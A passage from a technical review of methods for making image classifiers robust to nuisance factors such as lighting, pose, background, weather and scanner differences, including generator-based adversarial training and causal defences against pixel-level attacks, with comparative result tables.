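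Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, did train against such a search, over 13 to 69 factors at once. Their programs draw simple scenes from a list of numbers that set the layout, lighting, shape and pose. An earlier method, *Adversarial Domain Randomization* (2018), also let an adversary choose a simulator's settings, but it was designed to improve average performance on a target dataset, while Nugent and Deng trained for worst-case performance and measured it.

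Their programs produce the correct answer along with each picture. If the search moves a chair, the program also redraws the outline that the model should find. The search can therefore change content factors as well as nuisance factors without making a label wrong, which avoids the problem that AttGAN had. But the test no longer isolates a single factor, so when the error on a scene is high, the experimenter cannot tell whether the lighting or the pose caused it.

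The search keeps 16 bell-shaped distributions over settings. Each training step uses 14 scenes drawn from each distribution, plus 32 random scenes. The search regularly shifts the distributions towards the scenes with the highest error, and periodically restarts those that find only easy scenes or crowd together. The model trains on every scene that the search draws, so little computation is wasted.

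Nugent and Deng measured the worst-case error of each trained model by searching for hard scenes with six methods, using a million scenes per method, and then testing the model on the hardest scenes found for every other model. The table shows the highest error, averaged over five training runs. The middle results column shows a method that draws random scenes and trains only on the worst 5% of them.

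| Task | Factors | Random scenes | Worst 5% of random scenes | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a surface faces | 25 | 43.4° | 38.4° | 27° |
| Outlining a chair, simple scenes (loss) | 13 | 4.78 | 3.72 | 2.16 |
| Outlining chairs, full scenes (loss) | 69 | 2.50 | 2.49 | 0.87 |
| Position of a person's joints | 49 | 742 mm | 691 mm | 389 mm |

Picking the worst of a few random draws worked well with three factors, an angle and two shifts. With 69 factors it brought almost no benefit, presumably because the hard scenes occupy too small a part of the space for random draws to hit. The adversarial search reduced the worst error by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9 compared with training on random scenes. However, it increased the error on typical scenes, with the median error for a person's joints rising from 16 to 27 mm.

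Training was also unstable. In a 15-run repeat of the surface task, the median worst-case error was 24.5°, but two runs ended above 40°. On the scenes where those two failed, the other runs did fairly well, with an average error of 15.7°, so the scenes that cause failures seem to differ from run to run.

Large pretrained models also failed. Nugent and Deng searched for scenes where SAM 3, a general model for outlining objects, fails, and found errors more than 270 times its median error on both chair tasks. For SAM 3D Body, which estimates human poses, they found a joint error of over a metre. Neither model had trained on these drawings, although people can read them. No one has yet tested whether robustness learned in such scenes carries over to real photographs.

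### When the factor is not separate from the answer

Recent tests on real photographs show that general-purpose models still depend on orientation and position. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports on DINOv2, a model that supplies image features for other tasks. With a simple classifier added, the model's score for dividing a picture into objects fell from 0.76 to 0.46 when the picture was turned on its side, but barely changed under a cyclic shift.

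Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested whether slight changes to a photograph changed models' answers to questions about it. At least one of eight cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%. Rotating the image 30° one way or the other changed their answers for 15% and 16%, respectively. Both models are now several generations old, and these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

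Some of the rotated cases were not mistakes, because rotating a photograph can change the correct answer. One question, for example, asks whether a squirrel is climbing up. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore used a language model to separate the questions that depend on orientation from those that do not, and rotated the photographs through the full circle in steps of 30°. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed much more often, as they should, but a considerable number of the others changed as well. A digit classifier can treat rotation as a nuisance for every image, within a suitable range. For a model that answers arbitrary questions, whether rotation is a nuisance depends on the question, even for the same photograph, so penalizing every changed answer would also train the model to answer orientation-dependent questions incorrectly.

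## Tests on photographs and medical images

A formula cannot add snow to a street scene, put make-up on a face or make an X-ray look as if it came from a different scanner. For factors like these, the generator has to be a neural network that has learned the change from example images. This lets training cover factors that matter in everyday use, but the experimenter no longer knows exactly what else in the picture changes along with the factor.

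### Mixing the styles of faces

*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) used StyleGAN as its generator, a network that produces realistic photographs of people who do not exist. StyleGAN first turns random numbers into *latents*, numbers that describe the picture, and then draws the picture from them. Some latents act at coarse resolutions and set large features such as the pose of the head, while others act at fine resolutions and mainly set the colour scheme. Combining the coarse latents of one face with the fine latents of another gives the first face the second one's colouring.

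Their method, AdvMix, treats the coarse latents $c$ as content factors and the fine latents $s$ as nuisance factors. It uses the same worst-case objective as before, searching over $s$ and generating the image from $c$ and $s$ with StyleGAN's second stage.

AdvMix first needs the latents of each training photograph, but StyleGAN only generates pictures from latents. Gowal and colleagues therefore start from average latents and adjust them until the output matches the photograph, both in its pixels and in the features that a separate image-recognition network computes. Many different latents give the same picture, but some of them spoil the face when mixed with others. So they add a term that favours latents whose picture still resembles the photograph after random latents replace the fine ones.

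The inner search starts from five random draws of fine latents. From each draw, it takes gradient steps towards a higher loss, moving no latent by more than 0.03, and it can stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. For comparison, Gowal and colleagues also trained models on a single random draw of fine latents, which they call random mixing.

They tested the models on CelebA, a large collection of photographs of celebrities with labels for forty attributes.

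| Attribute | Ordinary training | Adversarial training on pixels (4/255) | Random mixing | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 90.2% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| Unnamed attribute 1 | 96.5% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| Unnamed attribute 3 | 83.5% | 81.4% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Unnamed attribute 4 | 78.1% | 76.6% | 76.4% | 79.5% |

AdvMix improved accuracy on unaltered photographs in all four tasks. It made about a fifth fewer mistakes about smiling than ordinary training. Random mixing had little effect on accuracy for smiling and lowered it for the last attribute. Gowal and colleagues withheld the names of three attributes because of their sensitive connotations, so readers can't check whether a new colour scheme would leave those labels correct. It would not for hair colour or lipstick, which are both CelebA attributes.

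A version of the coloured digits shows when the search matters. Each digit from 0 to 9 had its own colour in training, and the test colours were random. The simplest variant used only red, green and blue, with a linear classifier. Gowal and colleagues then made green and blue rare in StyleGAN's training images.

| Red digits in the generator's training data | Random mixing | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
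| No bias towards red | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| 99% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| 99.9% | 53.6% | 85.0% |

Random mixing draws each colour about as often as the generator produces it. If green and blue together make up one in a thousand draws, the classifier rarely trains on them. AdvMix selects such a colour whenever it finds one that causes a mistake. Its five random draws would include green or blue for only about one image in 200, but that may be nearly enough, since random mixing reached 83.2% when one digit in a hundred was green or blue. The gradient steps may have produced the remaining examples it needed.

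With an unbiased generator, random mixing scored 3.5 points higher than AdvMix, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to the instability of adversarial training. AdvMix's advantage also shrank in a more realistic variant with a full range of colours and a convolutional network, where it scored 98.8% with the most biased generator, compared with 97.6% for random mixing. Every colour in that variant contains some red, green and blue, so the network could learn about rare colours from common ones.

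### Learned models of snow, haze and brightness

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, learned their generators from two collections of unlabelled photographs, such as street signs in clear weather and in snow. The photographs don't need to be paired across the collections. They used a network called MUNIT, which splits each photograph into a description of its content and a short list of nuisance numbers $\delta$, then rebuilds a picture from the two. Varying $\delta$ can change the snow from a dusting to a blizzard. They used two nuisance numbers for small pictures and eight for larger ones.

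Let $P_A$ be the distribution of the clear photographs, $P_B$ that of the snowy ones and $P_\Delta$ a simple distribution over the nuisance numbers. The generator $G$ should satisfy

$$G(x,\delta)\sim P_B\quad\text{when } x\sim P_A \text{ and } \delta\sim P_\Delta.$$

The condition requires the converted photographs to look like the real snowy ones as a group, but it doesn't specify what should happen to any single photograph.

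Robey and colleagues then trained classifiers with three algorithms, each of which also uses the original images:

- Model-based robust training (MRT) uses a worst-of-$k$ search over $\delta$.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) uses a gradient search of $k$ steps.
- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) is random augmentation with $k$ draws per image.

In the comparison below, the classifiers were trained on labelled images from one condition, and the generator was trained on unlabelled images from both. The test images came from the second condition. SVHN is the set of house-number images used in earlier tests, and GTSRB and CURE-TSR are sets of traffic-sign images.

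| Change | Ordinary training | MRT | MAT | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, low to high brightness | 30.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% | 69.5% |
| SVHN, low to high contrast | 55.9% | 74.3% | 55.2% | 74.1% |
| GTSRB, low to high brightness | 40.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% | 48.3% |
| GTSRB, low to high contrast | 44.5% | 68.4% | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0% | 74.0% | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2% | 72.5% | 74.6% | 70.0% |
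| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 73.7% |

The learned generators help. Random augmentation with them averages 68.5% over the seven tests, compared with 49% for ordinary training. Part of that gain comes from the extra unlabelled images, which ordinary training did not use. MRT's search raises the average only to 69.4%, and the gradient search lowers it to 64.2%.

Robey (2024) took up this work in the dissertation *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, comparing one random draw with the worst of ten on twelve changes to digits and traffic signs. The scores never differed by much more than two points. The single draw did better on six changes and equally well on two.

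The design of MRT may explain part of this. In the published pseudocode, MRT adds up the loss over a whole batch of images and keeps the set of draws with the highest total. Easy and hard draws largely cancel out in that total, so MRT is closer to random augmentation than its name suggests. With the dissertation's batches of 64 images, selecting by total loss raises the average loss per image only about an eighth as much as keeping the worst draw for each image would.

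The tests also measured accuracy on images as they occurred in the second condition, without searching for the setting on which each classifier fails. In Engstrom and colleagues' rotation tests, worst-of-10 training had a much larger advantage over random augmentation under the worst change than under random ones. A worst-case test over snow or brightness might likewise show a larger gap between MRT and MDA.

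Robey suggests that the gradient search explores only the neighbourhood of its starting point and misses the variety that random draws provide. The pseudocode starts every search at $\delta=0$, whereas AdvMix starts from several random points. On one brightness test with house numbers, the gradient search scored 19.3%, compared with 33.3% for ordinary training. In another brightness test, going from one step to five lowered its accuracy from 81.9% to 75.6%. Yet it was the best method by 14 points on the brightness test with traffic signs, so its results depend heavily on the dataset.

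Random draws can be enough even when the spurious correlation is perfect. Robey put every handwritten 0 on a red background and every other digit on blue, then tested with red backgrounds only. An ordinary classifier scored 9.8%, the same as labelling every test image "0". Training with one randomly chosen background colour per image raised this to 97.5%, and training with the worst of ten random colours per image gave 97.4%. The generator was a formula that could produce every colour.

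### Stronger changes, combined changes and new datasets

A learned generator is more useful if it prepares a classifier for conditions beyond those in the generator's training images. CURE-TSR grades its weather effects from 0 (none) to 5 (severe). Robey and colleagues trained generators on levels 0 and 2 and tested classifiers on levels 3 to 5. At level 5, MRT scored 70.7% on snow and 70.1% on haze. Ordinary training scored 60.9% and 47.5%, even though it used labelled images from level 2 and MRT did not.

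Generators also worked on datasets they were not trained on. With MRT, a brightness model trained on German traffic signs raised accuracy on CURE-TSR from 47.6% to 73.0%. Applying two generators in sequence prepared classifiers for changes that occur together. For ImageNet photographs with altered brightness and contrast, random augmentation with both generators raised accuracy from 13.6% to 49.9%.

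For larger photographs, Robey and colleagues learned generators from ten ImageNet classes and trained classifiers on fifty others. They tested the classifiers on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial fog, frost and other corruptions to photographs. Random augmentation raised accuracy from 26.9% to 53.0% for brightness and from 16.3% to 36.0% for frost. For fog it reached 24.6%, below the 29.1% of AugMix, an earlier method that mixes in standard image distortions. AugMix scored about 1% or less on snow, contrast and brightness. Guessing among fifty classes would give 2%, so something probably went wrong in those runs, which makes them poor evidence that the learned generators are better. A program also made the fog and frost, so these results show that a network can imitate that program, which may be easier than imitating real weather.

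### Replacing the background

Most recent work on backgrounds uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The usual score is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among these four combinations. It is a weaker measure than robust accuracy because it doesn't involve testing each bird on several backgrounds and counting the worst result.

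Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, swap image backgrounds during training. Their method, AutoBackSwap, trains a small network to separate bird from background, using 287 images in which someone has marked the squares of a coarse grid that contain the bird. A second network fills the hole left by the bird. The program then resizes, moves and turns each bird and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background. None of these steps depends on where the current classifier fails.

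They also removed all 240 training images that break the pattern, so that every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Ordinary training then had a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%. Methods that give more weight to rare groups did no better, because there were no rare groups left. AutoBackSwap reached 92.2%, compared with 79.1% for an earlier method that needs an exact outline of every bird. A standard set of strong augmentations, which blends images and distorts colours, lowered worst-group accuracy to 15.9%, which suggests that more varied training images help only if they break the link between bird and background.

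The results were similar on a new set of artificial vehicle pictures, with 9.5% for ordinary training and 87.2% for AutoBackSwap. The gains were smaller on Spawrious, which shows four breeds of dog in artificial scenes. In the hardest Spawrious setting, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 64.3%. CLIP, a general model that had not trained on the dataset, scored 79.9% in that setting but only 31.5% on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dogs are common in the training data of such models and have no strong link to particular backgrounds there.

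*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) creates new backgrounds instead of reusing those in the dataset. Two existing networks find the object and trace its outline, and the image generator FLUX redraws everything else from a short description such as "lake" or "forest". Each training photograph gets four variants. The first stage of training acts as a consistency penalty on the classifier's internal representations, pulling together those of two variants of the same photograph and pushing apart those of different photographs.

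The second stage does contain an adversary, but one that chooses among groups of images. For each combination of label and background, the program keeps a weight $q_g$ and updates it according to the group's current loss $L_g$:

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}\,e^{\eta L_{g'}}}$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly the weights change. Groups with a high loss gain weight, so training concentrates on them. The program changes no images in this stage and never searches for the worst background for a particular bird.

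Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 70.8% with ordinary training to 92.5%, but only to 89.6% when Yadav and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained directly on the generated variants. Yang and colleagues similarly found in their rotation tests that a consistency penalty added robustness even when the changes were random. But a much simpler method, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data, scored 92.3%, and the 0.2-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Generated backgrounds helped more on MetaShift, a collection of natural photographs, where worst-group accuracy reached 81.7%, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative.

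Both studies removed most of the dependence on background without an inner search over images. Their test backgrounds came from a few broad types, such as land and water, which random sampling covers easily. These results provide little evidence about applications that must withstand one unusual background among thousands.

### Measuring reliance on age, sex and scanner

Two recent medical imaging studies use generators to test classifiers after training, not to train them. Both generators follow the three steps given earlier to produce counterfactual versions of a patient's image.

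Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, studied classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. For each patient they generated 16 versions of the X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages between 20 and 90. For $N$ patients, with $x_i(a)$ the version of patient $i$'s X-ray with attributes $a$, two of their measures are

$$R_{\text{average}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac1{16}\sum_a L(\theta,x_i(a),y_i),\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_a L(\theta,x_i(a),y_i).$$

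$R_{\text{worst}}$ is the quantity that adversarial training over age and sex would minimise.

To check the measures, Ibrahim and colleagues made classifiers with known and increasing biases. Some added a fixed amount to the score of every woman. Others learned from data in which disease was correlated with being female or with being old. A good measure should rise at each of nine increases in bias. The ordinary loss on the original X-rays rose in 6.3 of the nine on average, $R_{\text{average}}$ in 8.7 and $R_{\text{worst}}$ in 7.3. $R_{\text{average}}$ therefore tracked bias better than $R_{\text{worst}}$, probably because $R_{\text{worst}}$ depends on a single generated image and so is more sensitive to the generator's mistakes.

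Simple checks can miss such a bias. Adding a fixed amount to every woman's score does not change how patients rank within each sex, so a measure of ranking calculated separately for men and women stays the same. The generated images reveal the bias because the same patient's score changes with the recorded sex.

Even the classifier without any added bias had an average loss of 0.59 on the generated images, compared with 0.44 on the originals. Its worst-case loss was 1.85. On X-rays from a different collection, changing age and sex reversed 14% of its decisions. The classifier may rely on signs of age and sex, the generator may have weakened or added signs of fluid, or both. The measures alone can't separate these effects, and Ibrahim and colleagues advise using them together with checks on the generator.

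In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did one such check by comparing generated changes with real ones. They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one type of scanner and measured how performance changed on real X-rays from another type. Then they used a generator to make the original X-rays look as if they came from the second scanner, and measured the change in performance again. They did not search for the worst case, since each image had a single target scanner.

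Across 18 classifiers, changes in performance on the generated images had a correlation of 0.93 with changes on real images. Sharpening, the best of five simple alterations, reached 0.30. The generated images correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall, but were less reliable for ranking the classifiers, with a rank correlation of 0.49. Much of the 0.93 may therefore reflect the difference between the two scanner changes, one of which lowered performance and the other raised it.

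For recorded sex, the correlation was 0.85 and the direction was right in 83% of cases. For breast density in mammograms, the correlation fell to 0.69, and the generated images underestimated how much some scanners, including the hardest one, would harm the classifier's performance. On the hardest scanner, their average error was 0.031, only slightly lower than the 0.033 of the best simple alteration.

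### When the generator changes the wrong thing

All these methods share a weakness. The training objective contains only the pictures that the generator produces, so the model learns to ignore whatever differs between them, which may not be exactly the factor the designer named. The model is not trained to ignore any part of the factor that the generator leaves out, and it also learns to ignore anything else that the generator changes.

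StyleGAN's fine latents illustrate the first problem. They don't change the pose of a face, so AdvMix does not train the classifier to ignore pose, even though pose doesn't determine whether a face is smiling. The division into coarse and fine latents comes from StyleGAN's structure, which wasn't designed to separate what matters for smiling from what does not. The generator trained on 99.9% red digits was incomplete in another way, because it could produce green and blue digits but almost never did.

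The second problem can arise because a generator learns to match its output to real photographs. Suppose that 30% of the signs in the clear photographs are stop signs, but 50% of those in the snowy photographs are. A generator that only adds snow produces 30% stop signs, so to match the snowy photographs exactly, it would have to turn some other signs into stop signs. MUNIT's training also rewards keeping the content, which discourages such changes but does not rule them out. Robey assumes that the correct label stays the same at every setting of $\delta$, which is false if the generator changes a sign's type.

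Separating an object from its background is an easier task, but errors in it have the same effect. Roder and Schweighofer deliberately trained their detector on bad examples. When it learned outlines that were too large, so that they included some background along with the bird, accuracy fell only slightly. When the outlines were too small, accuracy fell sharply, because pieces of the bird stayed in the background. The program can then paste those pieces behind birds of the other kind, which teaches the classifier to ignore them. The quality of the filling mattered much less, since using the image's average colour instead of a trained network lowered accuracy by only a few points.

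In medical images, it can be hard to tell what the generator has changed. Stammel and colleagues warn that an edit to recorded sex may also alter anatomy or traces of how the image was taken, if these correlate with sex in the data. Suppose a hospital imaged most of its female patients on one machine. A generator trained on those images could learn to change the traces left by the machine whenever it changes the sex. A classifier that reacted to the edit might be responding to those traces, and training it to ignore the edit would not necessarily make it ignore sex.

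Worst-case search makes some of these errors more harmful. Suppose a generator damages the object in 2% of its settings. Random augmentation then trains on a damaged picture 2% of the time. A search over ten random settings finds at least one damaged picture 18% of the time, and often keeps it because the classifier gets it wrong. AdvMix found the rare green and blue digits in the same way, since a search tends to select rare and difficult pictures, whether they are valid cases that random draws would miss or mistakes by the generator. The mislabelled scenes in Gokhale and colleagues' tests also came from a search for unusual pictures.

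Better generators lead to better classifiers. Robey and colleagues saved a contrast generator at eight points during its training and trained a classifier with each version. The earliest version produced noise, and its classifier was about as accurate as one with ordinary training. Accuracy on real high-contrast house numbers then rose as the generator improved. Such a test needs real images of the changed condition that were not made the way the generator makes its images. Waterbirds does not meet that requirement for background swapping, because its test images are birds pasted onto backgrounds. AutoBackSwap almost exactly reproduces that process, so its 92.2% is weak evidence about errors that would appear in photographs where the light, the shadows and the bird's posture depend on the place.

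## Whether causal training helps against pixel-level attacks

Several research groups argue that attackers can fool networks with small, norm-bounded pixel changes because networks rely on nuisance factors, which is also why repainted digits and new backgrounds fool them. If so, training a network to rely on content factors should also protect it against these pixel changes. Other researchers have found evidence against this view, including cases where training against such changes makes a network depend more on backgrounds.

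### The argument behind CausalAdv

*CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) starts from the familiar graph of content, nuisance factors and label. It groups all the nuisance factors as "style" and assumes that style is independent of content.

They first argue that label and style become associated once the image is given. Suppose a light sensor shows how many lamps are on. Lamp A is the content, lamp B is the style, and a separate coin toss decides whether each is on. Knowing the state of B alone doesn't help us predict A. But if the sensor shows 1, exactly one lamp is on, so if we learn that B is off, we know that A is on. The same happens whenever we know the common effect of two independent causes.

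In the second step, networks learn this association because it helps them predict the label. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in which networks trained on wrongly labelled images still did well on ordinary test images. The training images contained tiny perturbations that matched the wrong labels, so the networks could learn predictive patterns even though the visible objects contradicted the labels.

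The third step concerns the attacker. With $s$ standing for a style, the probability of a label given an image is

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_s P(s\mid X)\,P(Y\mid X,s).$$

An attack could change either factor in this sum. Changing the first would require changing the style, such as the texture of the whole picture, which a barely visible perturbation can't do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack must work through the second factor, the association between label and style, and that adversarial vulnerability comes from relying on this association.

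The first step is weaker for clear photographs than for the lamps. If the sensor shows 0 or 2, we already know the state of lamp A, and knowing the state of B adds nothing. Likewise, if a photograph leaves no doubt that it shows a horse, its style adds no information about the label. The association can still arise inside a network, because the features the network extracts contain less information than the whole photograph.

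The conclusion also doesn't account for the possibility that a network relies on a genuine content factor but measures it badly. If the network recognises a horse's outline from a few faint edge pixels, an attacker can cause a mistake by corrupting those pixels, even if the network relies on no spurious correlation.

### What the added loss term does

CausalAdv tries to make the association between label and style the same for attacked images as for original ones. Let $h$ be the classifier, $\delta$ the perturbation found by the inner search, $s(x)$ an estimate of the style and $g$ a second classifier that predicts the label from that estimate. Training minimises the average of

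$$L(h(x+\delta),y)+\gamma L(h(x),y)+\lambda\big[L(g(s(x+\delta)),y)+\beta L(g(s(x)),y)\big].$$

With $\gamma=\lambda=0$, this is standard adversarial training. The part in square brackets is new.

Nobody has recorded the style of a photograph, so Zhang and colleagues construct it from the network's own features. The main classifier multiplies the final features $r(x)$ by a matrix $W_c$ to get a score for each class. The style estimate is

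$$s(x)=W_s\,r(x)+\sigma n,$$

where $W_s$ picks out directions perpendicular to those in $W_c$, $n$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is a chosen constant. If the features follow a normal distribution, and "perpendicular" takes their covariance into account, the estimated style is independent of the class scores. The program doesn't have to draw the noise, because a formula gives an upper bound on the average loss over all draws.

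"Style" here means whatever the main classifier's last layer does not use, plus noise. It may include traces of colour, lighting or background, but also parts of the object. The method therefore does not enforce invariance to any named factor.

CausalAdv's new term trains the style features to predict the correct label, both with and without an attack, which is the opposite of what a rival network does. If those features were independent of everything that determines the label, they could not predict it. In practice, the term adds a second classifier that uses other directions of the same features and must also withstand the attack. This could improve robustness even if the causal explanation is wrong.

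The table shows the effect of adding the term to standard adversarial training and to TRADES, the method with a KL penalty. All perturbations change each pixel by at most 8/255. The "best version" is the saved model with the highest robust accuracy, since robust accuracy on test images often falls if adversarial training continues too long.

| Test | Standard | Standard with CausalAdv term | TRADES | TRADES with CausalAdv term |
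|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered, best version | 83.6% | 80.4% | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 20-step attack, best version | 51.9% | 54.4% | 53.6% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 20-step attack, end of training | 46.4% | 51.8% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20-step attack, best version | 25.2% | 27.6% | 27.9% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network, AutoAttack | 49.6% | 51.6% | 52.5% | 54.1% |

The first four rows use ResNet-18, a fairly small network. AutoAttack, in the last row, is the standard test in this field. It runs several attacks and counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Some follow gradients, while one, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. The evaluator sets the size of the perturbation but does not tune the attacks.

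The term improved robust accuracy slightly in every comparison. On the larger network, it added 2.0 points to standard training, while switching to TRADES added 2.9. The largest gain, 5.4 points at the end of standard training, mostly reflects less deterioration late in training. By then, the CausalAdv model classified 83.7% of unaltered images and 51.8% of attacked ones correctly. The best version of the standard model had almost the same scores, 83.6% and 51.9%, so stopping standard training at the right time would have done about as well.

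### Using an instrument when the factor is unknown

Economists use *instrumental variables* to estimate an input's effect on an outcome when a hidden cause may affect both. For example, people with more education earn more, but ability or family background may influence both education and earnings. To isolate the effect of education, David Card used the distance from a person's home to a college. Living near a college makes education more likely and, by assumption, affects earnings in no other way. An instrumental variable must be independent of the hidden cause and affect the outcome only through the input.

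Suppose that $y=2x+3c$, where $c$ is hidden and also influences $x$. Comparing $x$ and $y$ across people would mix the effect of $x$ with that of $c$. But if an instrument raises $x$ from 1 to 2 while $c$ stays the same, $y$ rises by 2, and dividing the change in $y$ by the change in $x$ gives the true coefficient, 2.

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, apply this to images. Their instrument is a mask modelled on the human retina, which keeps more detail near one point and less further away. They centre the mask on each of nine points in turn. Because they choose these points without looking at the image, the mask is independent of any hidden cause. They also assume that evidence from real content grows in proportion to the share of the image that the mask covers, while the effect of a fragile local pattern does not. With $F(x_r)$ for the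 network's features under mask $r$ and $\alpha_r$ for its coverage, the penalty is

$$\sum_{r\neq r'}\big\|\alpha_{r'}F(x_r)-\alpha_r F(x_{r'})\big\|.$$

Suppose two masks cover 60% and 30% of an image. If a feature has the corresponding values 6 and 3, the penalty is zero because $0.3\times6=0.6\times3$. If a local pattern adds 2 to both values, the two sides of the equation become 2.4 and 3.0, so the penalty is no longer zero.

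On CIFAR-10, this method had the same accuracy under AutoAttack as standard adversarial training, 43.2%, without training on any attacked images. Combining the two gave 54.2%. However, an ablation on CIFAR-100 suggests that the causal penalty explains only part of the gain. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 0% for an ordinary network, 18.3% after training with the masks alone, and 23.1% with the penalty added.

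*Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) presents causal feature inoculation, which uses a different instrument, the change that an attack causes in the network's internal features. One network is trained to find features that still lead to the correct label, while a second is trained to produce worst-case features that prevent this. The resulting causal features then guide the training of a defended network. This instrument is harder to justify than a mask. An attacker normally computes the perturbation from the image, its label and the network, so a hidden cause that affects the image can affect the instrument too.

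### Keeping helpful backgrounds

The most recent method targets a factor that people can name. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a technique that uses *inverse* adversarial examples, which are images with small perturbations that make the model more confident in the correct label. Training then pulls the prediction for the attacked image towards this confident one. Luo and colleagues found that the added confidence often came from the background, because the inverse perturbations moved the model's attention away from the object.

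Their earlier method, DHAT, subtracted the background's whole contribution from the confident prediction. But when they removed the backgrounds from ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell for many classes but hardly changed or even rose for others. Their new method, High-Confidence Causally Aligned Training (HICAT), therefore adjusts how much it subtracts for each image.

It first fills the object with random noise, using a heat map from another network to locate it. It then compares the probability $p$ of the correct label for the whole image $x$ and for the version without the object, $x'$:

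$$s^+=\max(0,\,p(x)-p(x')),\qquad s^-=\max(0,\,p(x')-p(x)),\qquad b=\frac{s^+-s^-}{s^++s^-+\xi}.$$

The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. A third network learns to predict $b$ from the image. If $\check z$ holds the class scores for the inverse example and $\check z_B$ the scores for its background alone, training uses the corrected target

$$\check z^*=\check z-\frac{1-b}{2}\,\check z_B.$$

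A score of $-1$ removes the background's entire contribution, and $+1$ leaves it in place. Another loss term pushes the confident scores away from the direction of the background scores, most strongly when the predicted $b$ is near zero.

Luo and colleagues interpret a positive $b$ as a sign that the background is helpful or neutral, but the formula doesn't establish this. Only one of $s^+$ and $s^-$ can be above zero, so $b$ is close to $+1$ whenever the whole image is clearly more convincing than the background alone. A value near $+1$ therefore shows that the object matters. Testing whether the background helps would require removing the background and keeping the object.

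The score is still useful in training. On CIFAR-10, HICAT scored 54.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.0% when a fixed $b=0$ replaced the learned score, and 53.1% for DHAT. Accuracy on unaltered images was 85.9%, two points above DHAT's. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 41.7% to 42.9%. Replacing the heat maps with more accurate masks from the outlining model SAM raised the CIFAR-10 result to 56.1%, which is some evidence that separating object from background contributes to the gain.

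### How pixel training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, dispute the claim that spurious correlations are the origin of adversarial vulnerability. They begin with a linear model that predicts a number $y$ as $\theta^\top x$. Some inputs are *core* features, on which $y$ depends, and others are *spurious* features, which only correlate with the core ones. For an attack of size $\varepsilon$ under the norm $p$, the worst-case squared error has an exact formula:

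$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\theta^\top(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-\theta^\top x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The attack adds $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ to the ordinary error, so adversarial training favours weights with a small $\|\theta\|_q$. This norm is the Euclidean length of the weights if the attack's Euclidean size is limited, and the sum of their absolute values if the change to each feature is limited, as in the usual pixel attacks.

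A two-feature example shows the effect. Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the core and spurious features both equal $y$ throughout training. All three models below predict perfectly without an attack. In the last row, the spurious feature is instead $3y$, so it needs only a third of the weight.

| Model | Weights (core, spurious) | Added error per unit of $\varepsilon$, Euclidean limit | Added error per unit of $\varepsilon$, limit on each feature |
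|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both features | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Both, spurious one larger | 0.5, 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Under the Euclidean limit, an attacker must divide the perturbation between the two features if the model uses both, so relying on the spurious feature improves robustness. Under the limit on each feature, the attacker can change both fully, and the spurious feature helps only if it is larger than the core feature. But if the correlation reverses, so that the spurious feature equals $-y$, the model with both features predicts $0.5-0.5=0$, and its output is the same for both labels. In the first row, a model that relies only on the core feature is still vulnerable to attack.

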